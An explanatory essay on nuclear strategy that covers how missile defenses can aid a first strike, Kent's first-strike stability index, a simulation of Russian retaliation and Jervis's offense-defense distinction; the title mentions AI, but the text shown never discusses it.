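# Defensive systems read as offensive: missile defense, the ABM Treaty, first-strike fears and the case of AI

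## What do first strikes, retaliation and missile defenses have to do with each other?

Missile defense is the use of sensors and interceptors to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. The United States has spent more than $400 billion (in 2020 dollars) on it since 1957, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, the American Physical Society's 2025 assessment of whether such systems work. Most modern American interceptors destroy their targets by colliding with them, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls hit-to-kill. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, which steers into the path of the incoming warhead, and the collision destroys both.

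A missile-defense interceptor cannot harm anyone on the ground, except through falling debris. It cannot destroy a missile in its shelter, and it is of no use until someone else has fired. Yet it alarms the governments whose missiles it would stop. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to limit defenses that, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018) notes, both sides then considered destabilizing. American missile defense still worries Moscow and Beijing. The reason it could worry even a government that has no plan to attack lies in what keeps nuclear-armed states from attacking each other.

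### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The weapons a state could still fire after such an attack are its retaliatory force. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that only these weapons deter. The United States and the Soviet Union could each obliterate the other, but an attacker who expected to destroy the other side's bombers and missiles on the ground would have little to fear from them.

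Schelling compared nuclear states to gunfighters in the Old West. With a revolver, either man could kill the other and perhaps survive, so each had a reason to draw first and knew that the other did too. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, drawing first would gain nothing. The equivalent between nuclear states is mutual vulnerability, in which each side can devastate the other even after being struck first.

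By this reasoning, weapons that threaten only people are less dangerous than weapons that threaten other weapons, a conclusion most people find perverse. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot touch the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. The dangerous weapons are those accurate enough to find and destroy missiles and bombers, an ability strategists call counterforce, as opposed to the ability to destroy cities. In an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Schelling (1960) described a matching change in arms control. Negotiators had begun to see the power to retaliate as something to make more secure and less hasty, rather than something to reduce, as disarmament in the older sense would have done.

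Building counterforce weapons does not prove that a government wants war. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, observed that both superpowers had built such forces partly to reduce damage to themselves if deterrence failed. A state can pursue this aim, called damage limitation, by destroying enemy weapons before launch or by intercepting them afterwards. Combining the two could make even a limited defense threatening, because a defense that could not stop a full attack might stop retaliation weakened by a first strike. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) described the fear among potential US adversaries that precise weapons could hit their nuclear forces on the ground and missile defenses could then "mop up" whatever survived.

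### Why some weapons survive better than others

How badly a first strike would weaken retaliation depends on the weapons in the retaliatory force. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), meaning one with a range above 5,500 kilometers, often sits in a silo, a hardened underground shaft. An attacker knows where to aim because the silo doesn't move, but a warhead has to land very close to destroy it. Silos gave less protection as missiles became more accurate. By 1985 the US Department of Defense estimated that part of the Soviet Union's force of SS-18 missiles could destroy more than 80 percent of American silos. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that estimate along with considerable doubt about it, because nobody had ever tried to coordinate an attack on that scale.

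Mobile launchers rely on concealment instead. The Soviet Union put its first unit of road-mobile ICBMs into service in 1976. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council explains that in a period of threat the launchers were to scatter over a wide area, often under forest cover, which would force an attacker to use far more warheads against them. Missiles on trains fall between those in silos and those on trucks in survivability.

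Submarines are the hardest to find. In June 1985 Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that the Soviets had no realistic possibility of deploying, in the 1990s, a system that could seriously threaten American missile submarines on patrol. A quarter of a century earlier, Schelling had reasoned that a country whose submarines cannot be found does not need to strike first in order to strike at all, and that Americans should therefore perhaps be glad if the Soviets had some too. Communication is the weak point, because orders reach silos more reliably than submerged submarines.

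Bombers on an airfield are easy to destroy, so they survive a missile attack only if they take off before the missiles land. They also take hours to reach their targets, while an ICBM takes about half an hour.

An attack is harder to time against several kinds of weapon than against one. The Office of Technology Assessment worked through the timing of a Soviet strike on American bases. To hit missile silos and bomber bases at the same moment, the Soviets would have to launch their ICBMs before their faster submarine missiles, which would give American bomber crews enough warning to take off and escape. If the Soviets launched everything at once, missiles from submarines near the American coast would hit the bomber bases first, and the United States could launch its ICBMs before the Soviet ones arrived.

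A larger missile force is also harder to destroy in a first strike. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, facing an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one target. If the state has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. Against 400 missiles the enemy needs more than 800, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. Quadrupling the force therefore means the enemy needs about twelve times as many missiles. This calculation assumes one warhead per missile. Later missiles carried several warheads that could fly to separate targets, so one attacking missile could threaten several silos.

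Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, found that both countries have kept a secure retaliatory force for decades by such means. The two countries also wrote the idea of protecting their ability to retaliate into agreements. According to the Carnegie Endowment, under the START I treaty of 1991, Moscow raised the share of mobile missiles in its arsenal, and Washington committed to emphasizing missiles on submarines.

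### The flight of a missile, and where a defense can reach it

An ICBM fired from North Korea at Boston would cover about 11,000 kilometers in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society divides such a flight into three phases, and the defender has different opportunities in each.

During the boost phase, the rocket engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright exhaust that satellites can detect. Warheads and decoys are still aboard, so one hit would stop them all, but there is little time to make it. An interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft must typically start within about 500 kilometers of the point of interception, fly at 5 kilometers per second or more, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Even for North Korea, the easiest case geographically, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* estimates that interceptors would have only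 about 100 to 200 seconds to reach the missile. Newer solid-fuel rockets leave even less time. North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for its liquid-fueled Hwasong-15. Interceptors in orbit could pass over any launch site, but each one soon moves on, so a defender would need many hundreds or even thousands in orbit to keep one within reach of a single site.

The midcourse phase begins when the missile's engines stop. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for more than one attempt to intercept it, and interceptors at a few bases can cover a whole country. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the deployed system that protects the continental United States, works in this phase.

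The main difficulty in intercepting warheads in space is that there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can release many such decoys, built to look like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. Spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation drift along with them. The kill vehicle's own sensor detects all these objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

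The United States has 44 of these interceptors, and the American Physical Society expects the operators to fire four or five at each object they cannot rule out, so about ten convincing objects would exhaust the supply. Extra shots also add little if they all fail because nobody knows which object is the warhead. The attacker faces some uncertainty too. States keep their decoys secret, and a decoy that closely imitates a warhead may need flight tests before its builders can trust it.

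The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavier warhead, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors therefore have to be close to whatever they protect and can cover only a limited area, such as a city, a command post or a field of missile silos.

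A terminal defense around a missile field protects the retaliatory force but leaves the population exposed. A territorial defense covers the whole country, including the people whose exposure is supposed to restrain their government. Schelling thought that protecting people also requires a more effective defense than protecting missiles does. He considered an even chance of saving Chicago from a large nuclear bomb a poor prospect, but thought a defense that saved a large fraction of the striking force could be more than enough to deter an attack.

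### Two kinds of stability

Analysts judge weapons and defenses partly by their effect on "strategic stability". Governments use the phrase loosely, but in its narrower sense it covers crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first during a crisis. Acton ties it specifically to the fear that the other side is about to strike. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons in answer to the other side's. Acton treats both pressures as the result of the same fear, which could push leaders to launch within minutes, put bombers on alert within days, or enlarge the arsenal over years. In August 1978, for example, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast.

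A missile defense can make an attack less likely in a crisis and still speed up an arms race. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if a shield makes the result of an attack harder to predict, a cautious leader may hesitate to attack in a crisis. The same unpredictability gives military planners on both sides a reason to order more missiles and interceptors. Something like this happened during the Cold War, when each superpower deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads. The American Physical Society lists the worry that defenses might stop some of those warheads among the important causes of the buildup.

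Some specialists think the whole concept is too vague to use. Podvig (2012), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, objected that the numbers behind it have always been arbitrary. In the early 1980s, American intelligence agencies estimated that after a surprise Soviet attack, the surviving submarines, bombers and land-based missiles could each destroy about 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value. Many in Washington nevertheless argued that American forces were dangerously vulnerable. Podvig's objection works well against anyone who claims to know how much retaliation is enough, but less well against the simpler claim that vulnerable forces increase the pressure to fire early.

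Another objection is that wars start over politics, not over how well missile silos are protected. Acton agrees but says stability matters once politics has brought two states to the brink of war. He also thinks a frightened government is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike. That makes such a first strike rather unlikely, though planners still have to prepare for it.

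### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that make one state safer make another less safe. Suppose a government builds interceptors because it fears a small nuclear power. Planners in a larger rival state count the missiles they would have left after a first strike against them, subtract those the interceptors might stop, and ask for more. The first government sees this buildup as hostile. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. How bad the spiral gets depends partly on whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, a question that the political scientist Robert Jervis made central to the subject.

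What a missile defense lets its owner do can differ from what a rival infers from the decision to build it. The first depends on how well the system works, on the owner's counterforce and on how much of the rival's force would survive. The second may depend little on how well the system works now. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy, so the rival's planners have to guess how capable the system will be in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst. The American Physical Society concluded that a defense against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, while its effects on the arms race begin at once.

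## How can a shield that would fail against a full attack help a first strike?

The effect is mostly arithmetic and can be shown with two hypothetical countries. Suppose country B has 1,500 nuclear warheads that can reach country A, and A has 200 interceptors, each with an independent 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If B fires everything and A sends two interceptors at each warhead it tries to stop, A can target 100 warheads. Both interceptors miss one time in four, so on average A destroys 75 warheads and 1,425 get through. The shield stops 5 percent of the attack, which is too little to protect the people living in A.

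Now suppose A strikes first and destroys 90 percent of B's warheads before launch. B retaliates with the remaining 150. A fires as before and again stops 75, but this time 75 is half of the attack. The shield has not improved. It destroys the same number of warheads either way, and the first strike has made that number matter. (A could do a little better by sending one interceptor at every warhead and using the 50 left over as second shots, which would stop 87 or 88.)

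If the first strike destroys 98 percent, B has 30 warheads left. A can send six interceptors at each and keep 20 in reserve. A warhead gets past six such shots one time in 64, so on average about 0.5 of the 30 warheads reach A. The chance that none does is 63/64 to the 30th power, or about 62 percent.

The outcome depends mostly on the first strike, and a small change in how well it goes matters a great deal. If it destroys 95 percent instead of 98, B has 75 warheads left, A can spare only two or three interceptors for each, and about 12 get through. With the shield, A's first strike still has to destroy nearly everything, but it no longer has to destroy everything.

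### Decoys and shared flaws

B can undo this result without adding warheads. Suppose each of the 30 surviving warheads travels with nine decoys that A's sensors cannot distinguish from warheads. A now faces 300 objects with 200 interceptors. If A fires one interceptor at each of 200 objects, it aims at about 20 real warheads and destroys 10 of them. The remaining 20 warheads arrive. A would need 1,800 interceptors to fire six at every object.

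Some specialists expect real decoys to work well. Glaser and Fetter judged in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2001) that any state able to put a nuclear weapon on an intercontinental missile could also build countermeasures that would defeat the American system then under development.

The 62 percent also depends on interceptors failing independently. Interceptors that share a design, radars and software may well fail together. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a flaw that makes all 200 miss, and that they otherwise work as before. The chance that nothing gets through falls only to 56 percent, but the average number of arrivals rises from about 0.5 to more than 3, because all 30 warheads land if the flaw is there. Buying more interceptors of the same kind cannot bring that average below 3. At the extreme, the 50 percent figure might mean that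 either every interceptor works or none does, in which case A would face equal chances of no damage and 30 nuclear explosions.

Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, calculated how well a defense must perform to reach a chosen probability that no warhead leaks through. The model separates an interceptor's chance of a kill from the chance that the sensors detect, track and correctly classify the warhead. This makes it possible to calculate how much extra shots help when the sensors may mistake a warhead for a decoy. If interceptors destroy 80 percent of the warheads they aim at and the sensors recognize half, two shots per warhead stop 64 percent of warheads when each shot gets an independent chance at recognition. They stop only 48 percent when both shots depend on the same recognition, and further shots cannot raise that above 50 percent.

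### American estimates of the Soviet shield

Critics of American missile defense use this reasoning, but US intelligence analysts also applied it to the Soviet Union. In an intelligence estimate, the CIA (1982) judged that Soviet leaders would probably not have high confidence in their missile defenses against a large, full-strength American attack, but would see much more value in them if a well-coordinated Soviet first strike had already weakened the American reply.

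In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig quotes a 1983 National Intelligence Estimate that repeated the judgment, crediting Soviet defenses with "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". Both documents record American guesses about Soviet thinking, so they are poor evidence that Moscow planned to strike first but good evidence that analysts in Washington took an imperfect Soviet shield seriously. Podvig points out that a Soviet official who applied the same logic to American plans could only conclude that the plans were meant to weaken Soviet deterrence.

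The same logic extends to civil defenses such as shelters, which are even more plainly protective than interceptors. These defenses also counted as destabilizing under the theory of stability that American officials openly endorsed for much of the Cold War, because they might reduce the harm from an opponent's attack (Payne, 2021).

### Measuring the temptation to strike first

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at the research organization RAND, tried to measure how strongly a given balance of forces would tempt either side to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the losses from striking first with the losses from waiting and risking the other side's first strike, as a leader may do in a crisis. Analysts usually compared the losses from starting a nuclear war with peace, which brings none, and found that starting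 one made no sense.

Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008, explained how the team turned this comparison into an index. A country's cost is the share of everything it values that it loses, plus a smaller penalty for the damage it fails to inflict:

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − rival's damage)

The 0.3 was Kent's choice, and a user of the method can put in another number. If both sides lose 70 percent, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index multiplies two ratios:

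index = (A's cost of striking first ÷ A's cost of striking second) × (B's cost of striking first ÷ B's cost of striking second)

An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first. The index falls to 0 if either side could strike first and lose nothing.

In an invented example, if A strikes first, A loses 10 percent of what it values and B loses 80 percent. If B strikes first, A loses 80 percent and B loses 70 percent. A's cost is then 0.16 for striking first and 0.89 for striking second, while B's costs are 0.76 and 1.07. The index is about 0.13, which indicates a very unstable situation.

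Each ratio gives a threshold for striking first. Waiting is worse only if the other side attacks, so A does better by striking first once it puts the chance of an attack by B above 0.16 ÷ 0.89, or 18 percent. B's threshold is 71 percent. A's shield does most of its harm by lowering A's threshold, but it also lowers B's, since B knows that if it waits and A attacks, it will suffer badly and be able to do little in return.

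Kent and Randall DeValk also considered what would happen if both superpowers built shields. In one of their hypothetical cases, each shield can stop up to 3,800 warheads in any missile attack. The Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 warheads suited to destroying silos, and 1,200 get past the American shield. The United States has 800 warheads left on land and 3,000 at sea. It fires all 3,800, and the Soviet shield stops every one.

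If the United States strikes first instead, none of its 1,500 silo-destroying warheads get through. The Soviet Union replies with 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 get through. The shields are identical, but only the Soviet Union can save itself by attacking, because it has far more weapons able to destroy silos. Kent called such a position "conditional survival". The calculation covers only ballistic missiles and leaves out American bombers, which could still have retaliated.

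Kent and David Thaler then calculated the index for many combinations of shields, using the offensive forces of about 1989. Stability was fairly good with no shields and with very large shields on both sides. It was lower in between, in a region Kent called a "sinkhole", where the American shield could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one about 2,000 to 5,000.

The index was also fairly high when only one side had a large shield, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. A country without defenses gains little by striking a well-defended rival first, because it will suffer terribly whether it strikes or waits. That situation is stable in Kent's sense, but it also gives the undefended country a strong reason to build more missiles.

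Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide shield built by either superpower to compete with the other's missiles would generally erode stability. They allowed that a shield sized for an accidental launch, an unauthorized one or an attack by a third country might be small enough to do no harm. The first planned phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defense program that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, seemed to them larger than that.

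Kent once explained the whole method to an SDI official, ending with a chart of the sinkhole. The official walked up to the screen, put a finger near the least stable point and said, "This is where we want to be."

In support of SDI, the Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that an American shield would make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis. Military planners tend to overestimate an opponent's forces, it reasoned, so Soviet leaders would doubt that a first strike could get past the shield. This is a fair point about a Soviet first strike, since the American shield in Kent's hypothetical case removes 3,800 of the 5,000 attacking warheads. But Soviet planners with the same habit would also overestimate how much of their own retaliation the shield could stop.

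### A simulation of Russian retaliation

Russell (2021) made a comparable calculation for modern forces in *Diverging Objectives*, a study published by the US Air Force's Air University. Russell started with two possible Russian forces, one with 1,536 missile warheads, just under the New START treaty's limit, and one with 920, which a later treaty might have allowed. Russell tested each against two possible American defenses. One resembled the system of the late 2010s, and the other was an expansion that Russian planners might fear over the following 20 years, with 164 long-range interceptors carrying five kill vehicles each and nearly 1,300 shorter-range interceptors in the United States and Europe.

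Russell then varied Russia's readiness, using survival rates from the political scientist Stephen Cimbala. A surprise attack on forces at their everyday alert level leaves 10 percent of them. If Russia has dispersed its forces during a crisis, a first strike leaves 10 percent of the missiles in silos, half of the mobile ones and 80 percent of those on submarines. Russia keeps 80 to 90 percent if it launches on warning, firing after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land.

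| Russian force | What Russia does | Warheads launched | Get past the existing defense | Get past the expanded defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 warheads | Strikes first | 1,536 | 1,440 | 711 |
| | Launches on warning | 1,324 | 1,230 | 523 |
| | Disperses, then absorbs a first strike | 753 | 670 | 110 |
| | Absorbs a surprise attack | 159 | 128 | 11 |
| 920 warheads | Strikes first | 920 | 831 | 277 |
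| | Launches on warning | 795 | 707 | 232 |
| | Disperses, then absorbs a first strike | 456 | 388 | 45 |
| | Absorbs a surprise attack | 95 | 69 | 8 |

The larger force behaves much like B's in the invented example. The expanded defense stops 54 percent of an all-out Russian attack, but 93 percent of the retaliation after a surprise American strike. The existing defense stops 6 percent of the all-out attack and 19 percent of the retaliation. With the existing defense, the American first strike itself causes nearly all the Russian losses, destroying 1,377 warheads, while the interceptors stop another 31.

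Whether the remaining warheads would be enough depends on how many Russia thinks it needs. Russell estimated that Moscow wants to be able to land between 167 and 428. The existing defense seldom changes whether Russia can do that. Against the expanded defense, Russia falls short every time it waits to absorb a first strike, and Russell argued that this would push Moscow toward launching on warning. Bruce Blair and colleagues, whom Russell cites, thought ten warheads would be enough for stable deterrence. By their standard, Russia falls short in only one of the sixteen combinations, in which the small force is caught by surprise and faces the expanded defense.

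Russell assumed that American interceptors are more reliable than they probably are, because the aim was to model what Russian planners fear. Russell also treated every shot as independent, which ignores the risk that a shared flaw makes many interceptors miss, and left out Russian bombers. These choices make the estimate of arriving warheads too low. Leaving out space-based interceptors has the opposite effect, but the figures are still best read as a worried Russian planner's worst case.

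### Do defenses mainly help the side that strikes first?

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled a surprise American attack on Russian forces at peacetime alert, when Russian missile submarines rarely left port. They found a good chance that the attack would destroy every weapon able to reach the United States. They argued that any missile defense the United States could plausibly build would be useful mainly alongside such an attack, because it would fail against the full Russian arsenal, but even a modest system might stop the few missiles that survived.

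In a reply in *Foreign Affairs*, which had published the article, Peter Flory, then an assistant secretary of defense, denied that the United States was seeking a first-strike capability. His denial may well have been true, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, and a Russian planner could not have relied on it.

The assumption of surprise is weaker. Lieber and Press modeled a surprise attack, but governments are most likely to think about striking first in a crisis, when the other side's submarines and mobile launchers will probably have left their bases. In Russell's simulation, nearly five times as many Russian warheads survive when Russia has dispersed its forces as when it has not.

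Their conclusion also holds only against large arsenals. If B had started with only 30 warheads, A would have had its 62 percent chance without striking first. American governments have usually said that missile defense is for stopping small arsenals like this, and that is a real use. But interceptors that can stop 30 warheads from a small nuclear power can also stop 30 that survive a first strike on a large one. Glaser and Fetter thought that even the limited defense planned in the 1990s might, if it worked, undermine Russia's forces in some scenarios. They expected Russia to worry more about the larger deployments that might follow.

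### Would a government act on these numbers?

If there is a 62 percent chance that nothing gets through, there is a 38 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion in A, including an 8 percent chance of two or more. Russell, who took Russian fears seriously, still thought that no American president would risk a single warhead on a crowded city except in the most desperate situation. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, noted that the United States then had several times as many strategic missiles as the Soviet Union and still could not strike first without suffering great damage. Rothenberg added that an attacker cannot count on the victim to stay calm. A government under nuclear attack might retaliate even if doing so served no purpose, and that possibility helps deter the attack.

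So A's odds would tempt only a leader who believes that war is coming anyway. Kent's index measures how much such a leader would gain by striking first, but not how likely a leader is to believe that war is coming. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, tried to include the decision-makers in the analysis.

The spiral of fear that Schelling described also requires both sides to have some reason to go first. A's reason is clear, but B has no shield, and if A's retaliatory force is secure, B cannot save itself by attacking. B could only use its weapons before it loses them. It has less drastic options, such as sending submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons. The work Kent described in the RAND memoir suggested that putting nuclear forces on alert makes war less likely, contrary to what people often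 assume, because weapons that are harder to destroy give the other side less to gain from a first strike.

Launching on warning is a more dangerous way for B to protect its ability to retaliate. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty chose not to treat the report as real. If a shield persuades B that it must launch before incoming missiles land, a false alarm like that one seems more likely to start a war than a deliberate first strike by either side. Glaser and Fetter similarly worried that Russia's reaction to an American shield might make an accidental launch more likely.

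Submarines weaken A's position further. Suppose 80 of B's 1,500 warheads are on submarines that A cannot find. A can no longer destroy 98 percent of the force, however accurate its missiles are. Even if it destroys everything else, its 200 interceptors must stop 80 warheads, and about 15 get through. Bombers also weaken A's position, because interceptors designed for missiles cannot stop them. Kent and Thaler thought the superpowers could not hope to shift from relying on missiles to relying on shields unless both kept effective bombers.

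B can also build more weapons. In 1964 Kent led a study of ways to limit damage to the United States in a nuclear war, from interceptors to fallout shelters. It found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and for less money. This cost-exchange argument has been a standard objection to missile defense ever since.

How well it works depends on where B puts the new weapons. If B adds one warhead on a submarine that A cannot find, A needs about six more interceptors to have the same chance of stopping it as of stopping each of the others. A can keep up only if those six interceptors cost less than the warhead and its share of the missile and submarine.

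If B puts new warheads in silos instead, and A can still destroy 98 percent of them, B has to buy 50 to have one left after a first strike. A again needs six more interceptors, along with enough accurate warheads to attack the new silos, and B may no longer have the cost advantage. Adding decoys to missiles that are likely to survive could be cheaper for B than adding warheads either way.

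## Can defensive weapons be told apart from offensive ones?

A's 200 interceptors threatened B only because A could also destroy 98 percent of B's warheads on the ground. B's planners can see much of what A builds but not what its leaders intend. The danger of the security dilemma depends heavily on what those planners can learn from the weapons they can see.

Jervis (1978) gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. People can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except criminals, but states seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

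### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is the offense-defense balance. The offense has the advantage when a state can more easily destroy the other side's army and take its land than defend its own. The balance affects arms races because it determines whether a dollar spent on defense can offset a dollar spent on offense, and it affects crises because it determines whether a state does better to strike first or to absorb an attack.

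The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell forces that only protect from forces that can attack. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Arms races and strong pressure to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | A milder security dilemma, in which states can often be safe together. Most of history fits here. |
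| **Forces can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | The safest world. Europe could have had it before 1914 if its leaders had understood trenches and machine guns. |

An advantage for the defense only softens the security dilemma, because each side's new weapons still make the other somewhat less secure. Forces that can protect but not attack would not have this effect. Jervis therefore wrote that being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. Peaceful states could recognize each other by the weapons they bought. They would have warning of aggression, since an aggressor would first have to build weapons for attack, and they could agree to ban those weapons.

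Some danger would remain even then. If attack is much cheaper than defense, peaceful states may buy offensive weapons too, and a government that is peaceful today may not stay that way.

In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) rejects the idea that great powers can escape the dilemma in this way. He argues that they always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Jervis himself admitted that treaties banning offensive weapons have been rare. His two examples were the naval agreements of the 1920s and the ABM Treaty.

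### Forts, tanks and air defenses

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Several of Jervis's cases support him. For example, Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them.

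Forts cannot move, but they can support an offensive by holding one border while the army attacks across another. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border against France, the countries of Central Europe would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies". Tanks can also serve both purposes. They led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a concentrated French tank reserve could have cut it off.

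Jervis still thought the distinction was useful. He agreed with the British foreign secretary John Simon, who said that practical people could see that some things lay well to one side of the line, even if the line itself was not sharp. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them could not threaten its neighbors much, even though an aggressor might want forts too.

It therefore helps to look at a state's forces as a whole. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Both countries kept the same kinds of warship, but Japan's fleet was too small to win far from home, and the American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without protected bases.

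Missile defense most resembles the Egyptian case. Interceptors are harmless alone and can be dangerous in combination with forces that attack.

### Why nuclear weapons reverse the categories

Between the wars, most statesmen considered weapons that threatened civilians offensive. Jervis, like Schelling, argued that nuclear weapons reverse this when neither side can protect its people. A state can then credibly threaten the other's cities only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies, because carrying out the threat over anything less would mean its own destruction. Jervis wrote that "in the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense," since a state that could protect its population would have more freedom to threaten war and change the status quo.

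Suppose country A puts short-range interceptors around its missile silos. If country B strikes first, more of A's missiles survive, so B has less to gain from attacking. If A strikes first, B can still retaliate against A's cities, because the interceptors are too far away to protect them. If A instead puts the interceptors around its cities, its silos are as exposed as they were without interceptors, and B's retaliation does less harm.

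Some other measures are easy to classify on the same principle. Jervis counted hardened silos and warning systems as purely defensive, since they do not make a first strike easier, and highly accurate warheads as mainly offensive. He counted ICBMs as both, because they could retaliate against cities or attack the other side's missiles. He considered submarine missiles defensive, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon for hunting other submarines. That classification no longer holds, because later submarine missiles were accurate enough to threaten silos.

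The reversal also depends on leaders believing that a secure retaliatory force is enough. Jervis conceded that if they think larger arsenals bring political influence, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, the forces a state needs for protection look much like those an aggressor would want.

American officials distinguished between defending missile silos and defending cities before Jervis wrote about the difference. In February 1969 President Richard Nixon asked his advisers whether defending cities would threaten the Soviets psychologically. According to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard answered that the Soviets would see it as a prelude to an offensive buildup. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, called protecting the population "historically a signal of going for first strike". But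 Packard thought using interceptors to protect American offensive forces would be stabilizing.

The following month Nixon replaced Sentinel, a plan to put interceptors around 15 major cities, with Safeguard. In *Press Conference No. 4*, Nixon (1969) said that Safeguard's sites had been moved away from cities because it did not defend them. The University of Toronto's *Memorandum for the Minister* describes the Canadian government's preliminary judgment that the new plan seemed less likely to escalate the arms race.

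### What a rival can check

Safeguard was harder to classify than Nixon's announcement suggested, because it was also meant to stop a small Chinese attack, and Packard had told the council that this required covering the whole country. A rival therefore has to consider how much territory a defense covers as well as what its sites protect. A rival can infer the purpose of a terminal defense from its location, but can infer much less from the location of a midcourse defense, because its bases can sit beside missile fields and still protect distant cities.

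The owner's counterforce matters at least as much, so a rival will also look at the number and accuracy of the owner's warheads and its ability to find submarines. This evidence can be ambiguous too. Jervis noted that the United States wanted anti-submarine forces partly to keep shipping lanes to Europe open in a long war, but the same forces might also find Soviet missile submarines. He thought it would be difficult, but not impossible, to design forces that could protect shipping without threatening those submarines.

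Being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones gives rivals warning only if a state cannot hide its new weapons and needs a fair amount of time to build them. A limited defense could expand before rivals had time to respond, which specialists call breakout, if its sensors already covered the whole country and a factory was producing interceptors. At the 1969 meeting George Lincoln, another of Nixon's advisers, suggested that starting to build without saying how far the program would go might help Smith in arms talks. Smith preferred to announce a number, and proposed limiting the American system to the size of the one around Moscow.

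The last thing to check is whether the equipment has another use. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. The limits of most weapons are harder to see. A launch tube that holds an interceptor may also fit a cruise missile, and an observer outside the base cannot see which is inside. Russia has made this complaint about American missile-defense sites in Romania and Poland.

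### Would only an attacker want it?

All these features help a rival judge whether a defense could help an attack. People often confuse this with a second question, whether only a state planning an attack would want the defense. The answer to the second depends on what a peaceful state would have bought in the same position.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, developed this reasoning by distinguishing states that seek only security from "greedy" ones, which want to expand for other reasons as well. A purchase is evidence of greed only if greedy states are more likely than security-seeking states to make it. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is greedy, and that a greedy state would build a shield nine times out of ten. If a security-seeking state would build one just as often, B learns nothing from the shield and should keep its estimate at 30 percent.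 If a security-seeking state would build one only one time in ten, B should raise its estimate to 79 percent.

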